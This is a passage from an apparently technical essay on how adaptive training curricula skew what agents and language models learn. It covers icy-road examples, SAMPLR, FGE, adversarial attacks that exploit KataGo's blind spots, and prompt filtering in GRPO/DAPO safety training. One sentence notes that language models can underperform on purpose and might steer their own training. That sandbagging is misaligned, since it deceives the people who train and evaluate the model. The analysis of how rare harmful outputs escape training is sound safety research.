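Driving fast is therefore better only when fewer than about 11.7% of bends are icy. On the real roads, 30% are icy, so driving fast would earn −0.8 per bend on average, and the car should drive slowly. But if only 5% of the bends in the teacher's levels are icy, driving fast earns 0.7 in training, and the car learns to drive fast. In deployment, it then earns 1.1 less per bend than it would by driving slowly. The car practised on both dry and icy bends, and it learned the best policy for the proportions it saw.

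*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Its example shows the opposite error. Ice is rare on real roads, but the teacher includes a lot of it in training because it is difficult for the car, and the car ends up driving slowly in good weather.

As with early and late braking, the proportions matter only because the car can't tell which kind of road it is on. They also affect how it should interpret weak evidence.

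For example, suppose the car feels a slight slip that is twice as likely on ice as on a dry road. At the true rate of 30%, the chance of ice after the slip is

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 46%.

For a car trained with ice on 5% of bends, the same calculation gives 9.5%, which is still below 11.7%, so the car keeps driving fast. If a slip were five times as likely on ice as off it, the figure would rise to 21% and both cars would slow down. Clear enough evidence can therefore correct the error the teacher introduced.

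A teacher that maximises regret exactly would not solve the problem either. Driving slowly has a regret of 0.7 on dry roads, and driving fast has a regret of 5.3 on ice. The policy with the smallest maximum regret drives fast at random about 12% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.62 in both conditions. With ice on 30% of bends, this policy earns an average of 0.17, less than the 0.3 from always driving slowly. Training also cannot reduce the 0.62, so the teacher could keep choosing hidden ice and neglect every level with a smaller regret.

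### Keeping the true odds while choosing the levels

The simplest fix is to always draw the hidden feature at its true rate instead of letting the teacher choose it. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 when correct, while the banana is correct the other 30% and earns 10. Always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3.

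Robust PLR did worst, because its levels kept switching which fruit was correct and the agent never settled on one. Domain randomisation used the true odds but had no curriculum to help the agent learn to cross many rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1. The best method let the teacher control the number of rooms but used the true odds to choose which fruit was correct.

This repair limits practice when the hidden feature is rare and affects the whole drive. If ice really covers 1% of the road, the car will seldom skid in training. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed *SAMPLR* (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the car learns from them. It uses a second simulator and repeats these steps while the car drives:

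1. The second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion.
2. It redraws the hidden ice, using the true frequencies and everything the car has experienced so far on this drive.
3. The car chooses an action, and the second simulator calculates what would follow.
4. The car learns from that reward and next state.

The teacher can thus get the car into trouble often, and the car still learns the true odds of what happens next.

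The researchers tested the method on a racing game with invisible ice that removes all grip. In the true distribution, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. They trained the agents on randomly generated tracks and tested them on copies of Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
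| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched the simpler repair at the true frequencies and did better on icier tracks. Ordinary Robust PLR performed worst in every row. Its agents encountered less ice in training than those trained with domain randomisation, probably because dry tracks are easier and earn higher returns, which raises the regret on them. A teacher designed to select difficult conditions can therefore give the agent too little practice in them, as in the example with 5% ice.

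SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any exact state, and someone has to know the true frequencies or estimate them from data. It also assumes the teacher never drops a level completely. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, because a teacher that maximises regret may put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret. A designer who expects both problems would also need something like ReMiDi.

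### Learners that influence their own training levels

Obando-Ceron and colleagues note that an adaptive teacher using the same rule for choosing levels can produce different training distributions for different learners. This is a problem for comparing learners by their training scores.

Suppose driver A succeeds 100% of the time on dry roads and 50% on snow, while driver B succeeds 95% of the time on dry roads and never on snow. A teacher that picks the levels with the highest learnability will give A only snow and B only dry roads. In training, A will succeed 50% of the time and B 95%, because B's complete failure on snow keeps the levels that would lower its score out of its training. Anyone who picks the driver with the better training score will choose B, even though A would succeed 75% of the time on an equal mix of roads and B 47.5%.

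*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how selection can favour learners that change their own inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In one test, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point immediately and raises it by a full point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to value only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

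Agents did this almost every time under a standard learning method. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward or set the agents to value future rewards. Agents that had been cooperating scored well because they benefited from their earlier choices, so the program copied them. Agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection, because the method did not separate the effect of the current action from that of the previous one.

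The researchers largely removed the effect by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent received the benefits of another's choices. This did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the readers' interests more.

None of these experiments included a teacher that picks levels, so they are only indirect evidence about adaptive curricula. But designers commonly train several agents and keep the best, which is enough to produce the error in the example with two drivers. Scoring every candidate on the same fixed set of levels would prevent it. Experiments have also shown that some language models can underperform on purpose, so a capable learner might in principle steer its training deliberately.

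### Positions that self-play missed in Go

KataGo learns mainly by *self-play*, playing both sides of each game. Its opponent is always as good as it is, and the positions change as it improves, so self-play is a kind of adaptive distribution. Self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained to exploit KataGo can beat it, even though they lose to amateurs. The most successful ones led KataGo into a rare class of positions that it badly misjudges. Several other top Go programs also misjudge these positions.

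KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimates in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* that such positions arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he explains that a simpler but incorrect way of judging positions works in more than 99.9% of natural cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the correct one. The mouse could neglect rare mazes for the same reason. Self-play can also leave out positions that both sides misjudge in the same way, because neither side has a reason to steer the game towards them.

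KataGo's developers had already used starting positions to fill such gaps. In 2019, they trained it for a week on a Go problem that earlier programs could barely handle, from a collection dating from 1713. As Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes, about 70% of the games started from the problem or variations on it, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve KataGo's normal strength. The developers gave it no information about which moves were good. By the end, KataGo handled the problem well and had found promising new moves, but there was no comparison run.

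In a later experiment, 5 to 10% of the training data used outside positions as starting states or as hints about unexpected moves. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the resulting networks might be slightly weaker in games against other versions of themselves, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely come up in those games.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of games from hand-written positions to address the newly discovered weakness, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many of these positions changed dramatically within two months, although some cases were harder to learn. The improved networks defended well against the original attacker.

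Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them. The table shows how often an attacker won using the same general class of positions. The search column gives the approximate number of continuations KataGo examined before each move. More search usually makes KataGo harder to beat.

| KataGo network | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
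| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before the added starts | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise between May and December 2023 doesn't mean KataGo got worse. The added starts made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, which let an attacker win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at a lower search setting.

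They then tried a more systematic defence. For nine rounds, they trained an attacker against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that attacker in 18% of its games. KataGo learned to beat each attacker and did not forget how to beat the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every round. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for KataGo, won 81% of games at a low search setting, though only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even at the highest search setting.

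Most of the successful attacks were variations on one idea. People see the differences as minor and find each variation about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one did not transfer reliably to the next. Adding starting states can therefore fix the cases someone has found without teaching the general skill. Practice starting at 20 m/s on snow might not prepare the car for a patch of ice halfway round the bend.

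Wu had suspected that the type of network was partly responsible. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and a specially trained attacker still won 78% of games against it. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. The KataGo project moved its training to transformers in August and September 2026, but that alone is a weak reason to expect the attacks to stop working. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists these attacks among the known imperfections of superhuman programs, and KataGo's contributors continued to train against particular blind spots through 2025.

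Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but the attacks are hard to find. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

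## Training for the largest safe set of starting conditions

Most of the teachers so far aim for high return or low regret. But control engineers often want a machine that can crash to stay safe from as many starting conditions as possible. A *starting condition* here is a level judged only on safety. It is *feasible* if some policy can start there and avoid failure forever. The *maximal safe set* contains every feasible condition, and safety coverage is measured against that set.

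### Calculating the safe set

The classical way to find this set is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which gives every state a value. The sign of that value shows whether failure is avoidable from that state (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026).

Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the car's distance from the edge of its lane, which turns negative once the car has left it. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the best possible driving can guarantee from then on. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), it satisfies

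V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) },

where a is the agent's action, d is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and s′ is the next state. The agent chooses the action that works out best if the worst disturbance follows. A state is in the safe set if V(s) is at least 0. Because V takes a minimum where a return takes a sum, good driving later can't make up for a crash. The equation also contains no starting distribution, so a rare state counts as much as a common one.

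For the car on the bend, without disturbances, the answer fits on one line. A start at speed v on grip μ is feasible if

v² ≤ 250 · μ · g,

where g is now the acceleration of gravity. If grip ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and speed from 5 to 20 m/s, about 1% of the levels are hopeless.

Few problems are this simple. The standard method calculates V on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) evaluates a vehicle with three variables at about 4.9 million grid points, and calls a uniform grid intractable for a drone with ten. At a hundred values per variable, the drone would need 10²⁰ points. Reinforcement learning can handle that many variables, but it gives up the guarantee. The overview of control methods in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists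 the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics as "none intrinsic".

### Why averages and worst cases both fail

Ordinary reinforcement learning also changes the goal from finding the largest safe set of starts to maximising an average over starts, which rare ones hardly affect. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small game in which an agent falls down a map and steers around obstacles. The agent starts in an easy region 90% of the time and in a hopeless one 9.99% of the time. The remaining 0.01% of starts lead into a narrow passage that requires a different manoeuvre.

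Drawing all starts equally often doesn't fully solve this. The same work analyses chains of decisions in which one wrong choice means failure. Longer chains give noisier estimates of how to improve the policy, so with equal practice the agent learns the longest chain most slowly. To learn all the chains at similar rates, it needs more practice on the longer ones.

Training for the worst case has the opposite weakness. If no policy can succeed from one of the starting conditions, every policy gets the same worst result, as the return-minimising teachers showed. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) similarly points out that no policy can satisfy a constraint requiring safety at all times if some initial states are infeasible.

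*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows what agents learn in this situation. In its Lava World, an agent on a small platform looks for a goal it can't see. The agent loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into the surrounding lava loses 15 points and ends the episode. A worst-case adversary, which was allowed to put the goal in the lava, always did so. The agent learned to jump into the lava at once, because it would lose 20 points by searching until the steps ran out. Domain randomisation taught the same behaviour, because most of the possible goals were in the lava.

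The proposed remedy, FARR, counts a condition as feasible if some policy can earn at least a chosen return there, and heavily penalizes the adversary for choosing any other. In Lava World, this gave the best worst-case result on reachable goals, ahead of training on regret. But FARR has to train a separate agent on each condition to test whether it is feasible. This takes a lot of computation, and an agent trained only on a very hard condition may fail even though success is possible.

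### How Feasibility-Guided Exploration works

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, by So, Yu and colleagues, proposes *Feasibility-Guided Exploration* (FGE), which estimates the feasible set while training a single agent. The formal aim is to find the largest subset of starting conditions for which one policy stays safe no matter which of them it starts in. In this formulation the policy can observe which condition it is in, so the problem of hidden ice does not arise.

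FGE relies on a difference between successes and failures. If nothing in the environment is random, one safe episode proves that a condition is feasible. A crash proves nothing, because a better policy might have avoided it. The program therefore stores every condition from which the agent has ever stayed safe, and trains a classifier on two sources. A fraction α of the examples comes from the store, always with the label "safe". The rest comes from recent episodes, labelled with what happened. For a condition θ in the store, the ideal output of the classifier is

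q(θ) = [α · D(θ) + (1 − α) · p(θ) · ρ(θ)] / [α · D(θ) + (1 − α) · ρ(θ)],

where D(θ) and ρ(θ) are how common the condition is in the store and in recent episodes, and p(θ) is the current policy's chance of staying safe there. The program treats a condition as feasible if q is at least 0.5. By default α is also 0.5.

Suppose the car once survived a fast start on snow but now crashes every time from that start. If the start is equally common in both sources, q is 0.5 and the start still counts as feasible. If it is three times as common in recent episodes as in the other source, q falls to 0.25 and the program treats it as unsolved. The ideal q is always 0 for a hopeless condition, but it is also 0 for a feasible condition that the agent has never survived, so the classifier can't separate hard conditions from hopeless ones.

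Each episode then starts from one of three distributions:

- In 88% of episodes, *exploration* draws from the original distribution but discards any condition that the classifier already considers feasible.
- In 10%, *rehearsal* draws from a growing list of conditions that the agent has survived before. In each round, the program adds the one where it predicts that the current policy will do worst.
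- In the other 2%, the *base* distribution supplies an ordinary random condition, so nothing in the original support drops out completely.

This gives a lot of practice to the starts that sampling by learnability leaves out. Suppose the car stays safe from every feasible start except those with grip below 0.25 and speed above 17 m/s. Uniform sampling would begin 2.4% of episodes from these exceptions. FGE would begin about 63% of episodes from them if its classifier is accurate, because exploration would then draw only from them and the infeasible 1% of starts.

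The gain is smaller when no policy can survive from most of the unsolved conditions. In the falling game, once the agent has mastered the easy region, only one exploration start in a thousand leads into the narrow passage. The agent still gets about nine times as much practice there as under the original distribution, but nearly all the exploration starts are unsurvivable.

The opposite mistake, marking unsolved conditions as feasible, is more harmful. A real classifier generalises from nearby examples, so it might make this mistake on a small pocket of unsolved conditions because the agent is safe all around it. Exploration would then skip the pocket. Rehearsal would skip it too, because in the published pseudocode it uses only conditions the agent has already survived. That leaves only the 2% of starts drawn from the base distribution, so the agent would practise in the pocket one fiftieth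 as often as under domain randomisation until the classifier stopped marking it as feasible.

### What the method gained

The researchers compared FGE with eight other ways of choosing starts, including domain randomisation, PLR, PAIRED, ACCEL, FARR and learnability sampling (SFL). Every method used the same learning algorithm and the same reward, which penalises only failure. Because nobody knew the true feasible sets, the researchers defined their measures by comparing methods.

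| Measure | Conditions counted | Share reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rate | Those that any tested method made safe in any training run | Those from which this method stays safe |
| Coverage gain | Those that some method made safe but domain randomisation never did | Those from which this method stays safe |
| Coverage loss | Those that domain randomisation made safe in at least one run | Those from which this method fails |

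The safety rate weights starting conditions by the original distribution, so the failures that motivated the method may barely lower it. In the falling game, an agent that fails from every start in the narrow passage still has a safety rate of 99.99%. Coverage gain is more informative there because it excludes the conditions that domain randomisation can already handle.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* reports that FGE achieved over 50% more coverage than the best earlier method on challenging conditions. FGE had the highest coverage gain in all five main environments, with a safety rate close to 100% in each. It also did best on two landing tasks where the agent sees only images and its remaining fuel, though the researchers compared it with only three other methods on those tasks. The version with a worst-case adversary came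 second in coverage gain in three of the five environments, but it always had the worst coverage loss because its training was unstable.

One driving task suggests why FGE did better. The agent shares a two-lane circular track with two other cars, whose speeds define the starting condition. At one very rare combination of speeds, the agent has to overtake through a tight gap. FGE started far more episodes from that combination than VDS, a method that prefers starts on which several value estimates disagree. The agent trained with FGE got through the gap, while the one trained with VDS crashed.

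In the other case, a one-legged robot starts somewhere above two floating platforms. If it starts over the small gap between them, it needs a special recovery to avoid falling through. The classifier soon marked the flat areas as feasible, and FGE eventually started a third of its episodes over the gap. By the end of training, the robot could recover from there. None of the other methods gave it as much practice over the gap. The ACCEL result is weaker evidence, because the version tested ran every batch of episodes to full length and so made far fewer policy updates.

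The researchers also tested the method with parts removed or replaced, mostly in the driving task. Without exploration, coverage dropped sharply. Removing rehearsal reduced the coverage gain less, but the agent lost more of the easy conditions and training became unstable. Replacing the classifier with a model of how densely the known safe conditions are packed also made results worse, although the better of two such models still beat PLR. Giving domain randomisation a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only slightly. These results suggest that the choice of starts produced most of the gain. The supporting theorem doesn't guarantee that training will converge here, because it assumes a simpler kind of game and an exact search for the worst condition.

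### Conditions that defeat every method

A condition counts as feasible in these scores only if some tested method, including the versions with parts removed, made it safe at least once. Conditions that no method solved drop out, whether they are hopeless or merely too hard for all of them. The true safety coverage is therefore

measured safety rate × share of feasible conditions that some method solved.

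The share of feasible conditions that the methods together solved is unknown. It can't exceed 100%, so the measured rate is an upper limit on the share an agent covers. If the methods together solved 80% of the feasible conditions, an agent with a measured rate of 99% would cover about 79% of them.

Of 10,000 levels for the car, about 97 are hopeless and 245 are feasible fast starts on snow. A driver that fails on all of these levels and no others covers 97.5% of the feasible ones. If every other tested method also fails on the fast starts, the driver's measured rate is 100%. Adding one method that survives them would cut that rate to 97.5%, even though the driver hasn't changed.

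The comparison between methods still holds. Within one environment, all the safety rates have the same denominator, so one method's relative advantage over another is the same as it would be with the true feasible set. But "close to 100%" is weak evidence about how much of that set FGE covers, especially since FGE was the only method to solve many of the hard conditions and so largely determined which ones counted.

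Counting every condition, including the hopeless ones, gives a lower limit, which is 96.6% for the car. Anyone making a safety claim could report both limits, and the gap between them would show how many conditions remain unexplained.

When the state has few variables, researchers can check a trained policy against an independent calculation of which states are safe. Yun and colleagues trained a backup policy to bring their three-variable vehicle back to a small region where they had proved a simple controller safe. At one speed, the policy could recover from 98.18% of the grid points that a reachability calculation classed as safe. They had no such calculation for the ten-variable drone. Its backup policy recovered from 69.3% of the sampled states near a height limit, but nobody knows how many of the other sampled states were impossible to recover from.

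Their complete system checks at each step that the backup policy could still recover, and adjusts any action that would prevent recovery. With this check, the vehicle and the drone each stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes. But the researchers accepted only starting states from which the backup policy succeeded, so the perfect score doesn't measure coverage of the feasible set. Without the check, the drone's trained policy broke the height limit in every episode.

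### When the same start can end differently

FGE's proof of feasibility requires deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same start and the same actions always lead to the same result. On a real road, gusts and loose gravel can change the result. Suppose the best possible driver survives some start only 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, that driver has a 99.4% chance of surviving at least once, and FGE would then store the start as safe. Rehearsal could keep returning to it because the policy does badly there, even though more practice wouldn't help. The FGE paper lists random dynamics as a limitation and leaves them to later work.

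The score has the same problem, since one lucky episode is enough to make a condition count as feasible. A claim about a real car would have to include how often the car may fail from each starting condition, and a single safe run is little evidence of that. Most of the FGE environments also stop after 1,000 steps, so "safe for all time" means in practice that nothing went wrong before then.

Another option is to require safety against every disturbance within stated bounds, as in the equation for V. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) defines its safe set this way for a road vehicle, allowing for errors in the model and for forces from the road surface. One safe run can't prove that a starting state belongs to this set either, because the worst disturbance may not have occurred. Even an exact calculation of the set would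 cover only disturbances within the bounds.

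## Prompts, tasks and partial answers as starting states of language models

A language model generates each word partly at random, so the same starting state can lead to a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Its starting states are also harder to list than the car's, where a grip and a speed define a level. A language model's starting state has up to three parts: the prompt, the tool environment (the databases, files and programs the model can use), and any text already written, such as earlier messages or the opening lines of the model's own reasoning.

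The prompt alone often doesn't determine what the model should do. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built GRADUS, a system for writing training tasks, give an airline's cancellation rules as an example. Whether a customer may cancel depends on the cabin class, the time since booking and whether travel insurance covers the reason. The same request can therefore call for a refund in one starting state and a refusal in another.

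### Who writes the starts

Laboratory staff and contractors write some training prompts, and others come from users' conversations. If the model is going to use tools, someone also has to build the environment. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that hand-built environments are expensive and cover a limited range of situations. Automated methods either write the environment as explicit rules, usually code, or train a neural network to imitate it. The researchers found well-established ways to check that a generated environment works correctly, but much less research on measuring its diversity, its complexity or its resemblance to the real world. It is therefore easier for a builder to show that each task works than to show that the tasks together cover the situations the model will meet.

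According to *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), practitioners adjust these environments by hand: after each stage of training, they read the logs, guess at the model's weaknesses and redesign the next stage. Chen and colleagues gave this job to the model being trained, Qwen3-4B, a small model learning to plan routes for several agents across a grid without collisions or falls into holes. After each round, the model received a summary of its failures and set three numbers for each grid size: the share of training puzzles, the density of holes, and how often an agent would have to wait for another.

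The model trained on puzzles with two agents, and its final test used more. With three agents, 51.7% of its plans were valid, compared with 40.4% after training on randomly chosen settings. With five, the figures were 18.7% and 15.1%. The model also became a better designer as it trained, but it could change only the settings that the researchers had made available. Its evidence came from a fixed set of validation puzzles generated with the random settings of the first round, so any weakness those puzzles didn't reveal would have gone undetected.

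### Tasks that the writer can already solve

When a language model writes training tasks, a program usually has a model attempt each one and discards those the model fails. This is sensible because an unsolved task may be broken, for example by asking the model to change a booking that doesn't exist. Ping and colleagues argue that the filter also biases training towards easy behaviour, because a task that combines more rules offers more chances for a mistake in the task or its solution. A model that handles each rule correctly 90% of the time will solve only 59% of tasks with five rules.

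GRADUS tries to repair failed tasks. A language model lists the conditions and possible outcomes of every action in the environment. It then combines these into task outlines, using a running record of the outcomes that few tasks have covered. If an attempt fails, the system uses evidence from the environment to decide whether to revise the task or search for a better solution. It accepts a task only when the proposed solution and the model's attempt lead to the same outcome and both follow the airline's rules.

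The counts support the argument about bias. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, but 75% of those recovered in the second round and 83% of those recovered in the third. A filter that discarded every task after its first failure would have lost the recovered tasks.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on GRADUS tasks, averaged 76% success across six groups of test tasks. Training on tasks written in three other ways, with the same task-writing model and amount of data, gave 45%, 51% and 59%. Repairing tasks explains only part of this difference. In a separate experiment on telecom support, adding repair to an otherwise similar system raised success from 71% to 75%, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points.

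GRADUS also needs at least one successful attempt. On one group of tasks, the model that wrote them solved 64% on the first try and 88% after retries with feedback. The other 12% may have been broken or just too hard for the model. The same uncertainty applies in Feasibility-Guided Exploration to starts that an agent has never survived.

### Why prompts with uniform results drop out

A second filter operates during training. Many laboratories train language models with *group-relative* methods, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the program compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it, is

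A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient.

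Training programs therefore often drop such prompts. *Dynamic sampling*, part of the widely used algorithm DAPO, keeps drawing prompts until every one in the batch has mixed results. Other programs save computation by predicting which prompts will have mixed results, much as sampling for learnability does with levels.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time. The chance that eight independent attempts all pass is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so the filter usually discards the prompt. Over a million uses of that prompt, the model would fail about 10,000 times. Sixteen attempts would still all pass 85% of the time, and it would take 69 attempts to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure.

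Discarding a group of eight perfect answers loses nothing in that update, but its later effect depends on whether the prompt is used again. If the prompt returns for ten passes through the data, with eight attempts each time and a failure rate that stays at 1%, there is a 55% chance that at least one attempt will fail. If the program removes the prompt after the first perfect group, or skips it because it predicts the prompt will be too easy, the failure will probably never appear in training.

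Some filtering happens before training begins. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang et al., 2026) used a set of problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. A problem that the smaller model fails 1% of the time would have one chance in a hundred million of being included.

When a rare failure does appear, the training method penalizes it strongly. A single wrong answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65, while each of the seven correct ones has 0.38. But the model makes too few attempts for such a failure to be likely.

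### Mastered prompts that the model forgets

Language models are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which makes it less safe to drop a prompt once a model has mastered it. While training a model that answers questions about images, Qin and colleagues went back to prompts on which all eight earlier answers had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), some of the new answers were right and others were wrong.

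That figure alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a model with a constant 3% failure rate on all of these prompts would produce mixed results in about 22% of reviews. A controlled comparison gives better evidence. The researchers started from the same saved model and reviewed a set of mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The delayed group fell further behind as the delay increased.

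Their remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered prompts. Every fifth step, it replaces up to a tenth of the batch with prompts from this queue. If the model answers one perfectly again, the prompt leaves the queue; otherwise it goes to the back. These reused prompts make up about 2% of all training prompts. ReMind raised the average score on eight tests from 60.3 to 64.1 with the standard group-relative method, GRPO, and from 61.0 to 64.5 with DAPO.

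Reviewing random earlier prompts at the same rate reached 62.9 with GRPO, so most of the gain came from revisiting old material. Increasing reviews to 10% of training prompts lowered the average to 62.8, perhaps because reviews displaced new problems.

ReMind also reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. On a validation set, the number of problems that the model had once solved but now got wrong fell from about 190 to 155. The model can also get worse at prompts after they leave the queue. Of the prompts that had left by step 200, the model later failed 11.5% on a stricter check that required 16 correct answers out of 16, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under ordinary training.

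### Topics that selection by difficulty neglects

Choosing prompts by difficulty also changes the mix of topics, even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a collection has 950 algebra and 50 geometry problems, and the model gets mixed results on 40% of the algebra and 10% of the geometry. Keeping only the problems with mixed results leaves 380 algebra and 5 geometry problems, so geometry's share falls from 5% to 1.3%.

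In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied how to choose training problems, using about 17,000 mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models. They grouped the problems by how the model represents them internally, which gave a tree of broad and narrow types. Their method, Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, works down this tree to choose each problem. It favours branches predicted to give mixed results, but spreads the batch across branches that seem about equally useful. For comparison, they trained other models with uniform sampling, dynamic sampling, and a method based only on each problem's difficulty.

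Models learned the training problems faster with methods that adapted to difficulty than with uniform sampling. But choosing problems by difficulty alone gave models less practice on rarer types than the tree-based method did. Models trained with dynamic sampling did poorly on Chinese mathematics tests and a set of science questions, both unlike most of the training data. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this was partly because the program fills each batch in order of arrival and skips the surplus, which can disproportionately remove rare types.

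The paper's own method did well on the science questions but worse than some others on several standard mathematics tests, and no method was best on everything. The clearest evidence that topic matters separately from difficulty comes from a variation that favoured training problems similar to a chosen set of test problems. Steering it towards one English mathematics competition improved scores on that kind of competition, while steering it towards a broader mixture improved scores on Chinese mathematics. The models learned the training set at similar speeds in both cases, so the difference would not have shown up in measures of training progress alone.

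### Training on easy or hard problems alone

The mix of easy and hard problems also affects which abilities improve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divided a set of mathematics problems by how often a small Qwen model solved them, then trained separate copies of the model on the easy problems, the hard ones or all of them. *Primacy bias* is a network's tendency to rely on what it learned first. In this paper, it means that reinforcement learning mostly improves answers to problems the model could already handle.

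They scored the results with Pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems, or on all of them, reduced the number of problems the model could ever solve, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. When the researchers extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model kept learning to solve problems that the original model had never solved, but it gradually forgot easier ones, and its overall Pass@128 fell.

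These studies of forgetting, topics and difficulty all used reasoning problems, so applying their findings to safety is an inference. A model that has learned to refuse some kind of harmful request could plausibly lose that behaviour while it trains on mathematics, and it could plausibly get too little practice on requests in uncommon languages. Pass@128, the measure in the table, is a poor guide to safety because it gives full credit for one success in 128 attempts. A model that refused a dangerous request once and complied 127 times would get full marks, whereas a safety rule requires the model to behave well in nearly all attempts.

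### Starting inside flawed reasoning

Starting a model in the middle of a mistake can make rare failures common enough to learn from. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can begin from reasoning that has already gone wrong. The walker that practised getting up from the ground learned in a similar way.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how easily bad reasoning makes a model's answers less safe. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model in a family of five and had the other four continue from there. The average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%. Starting from 200 words of the safest model's reasoning instead raised the share for one of the weaker models from 36% to 64%.

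RECAP, a training method first published in 2025, starts the model's answer with misleading reasoning on half of the safety prompts. For harmful requests, this reasoning comes from a poorly aligned model and leans towards helping, while for harmless requests that look risky, it comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusing. The model has to depart from that reasoning to earn the reward, and it is trained only on the words it writes itself.

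Peng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that look risky and 3,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO) on the same prompts.

| Test | 8B model, ordinary | 8B model, RECAP | 14B model, ordinary | 14B model, RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers after a flawed opening | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
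| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
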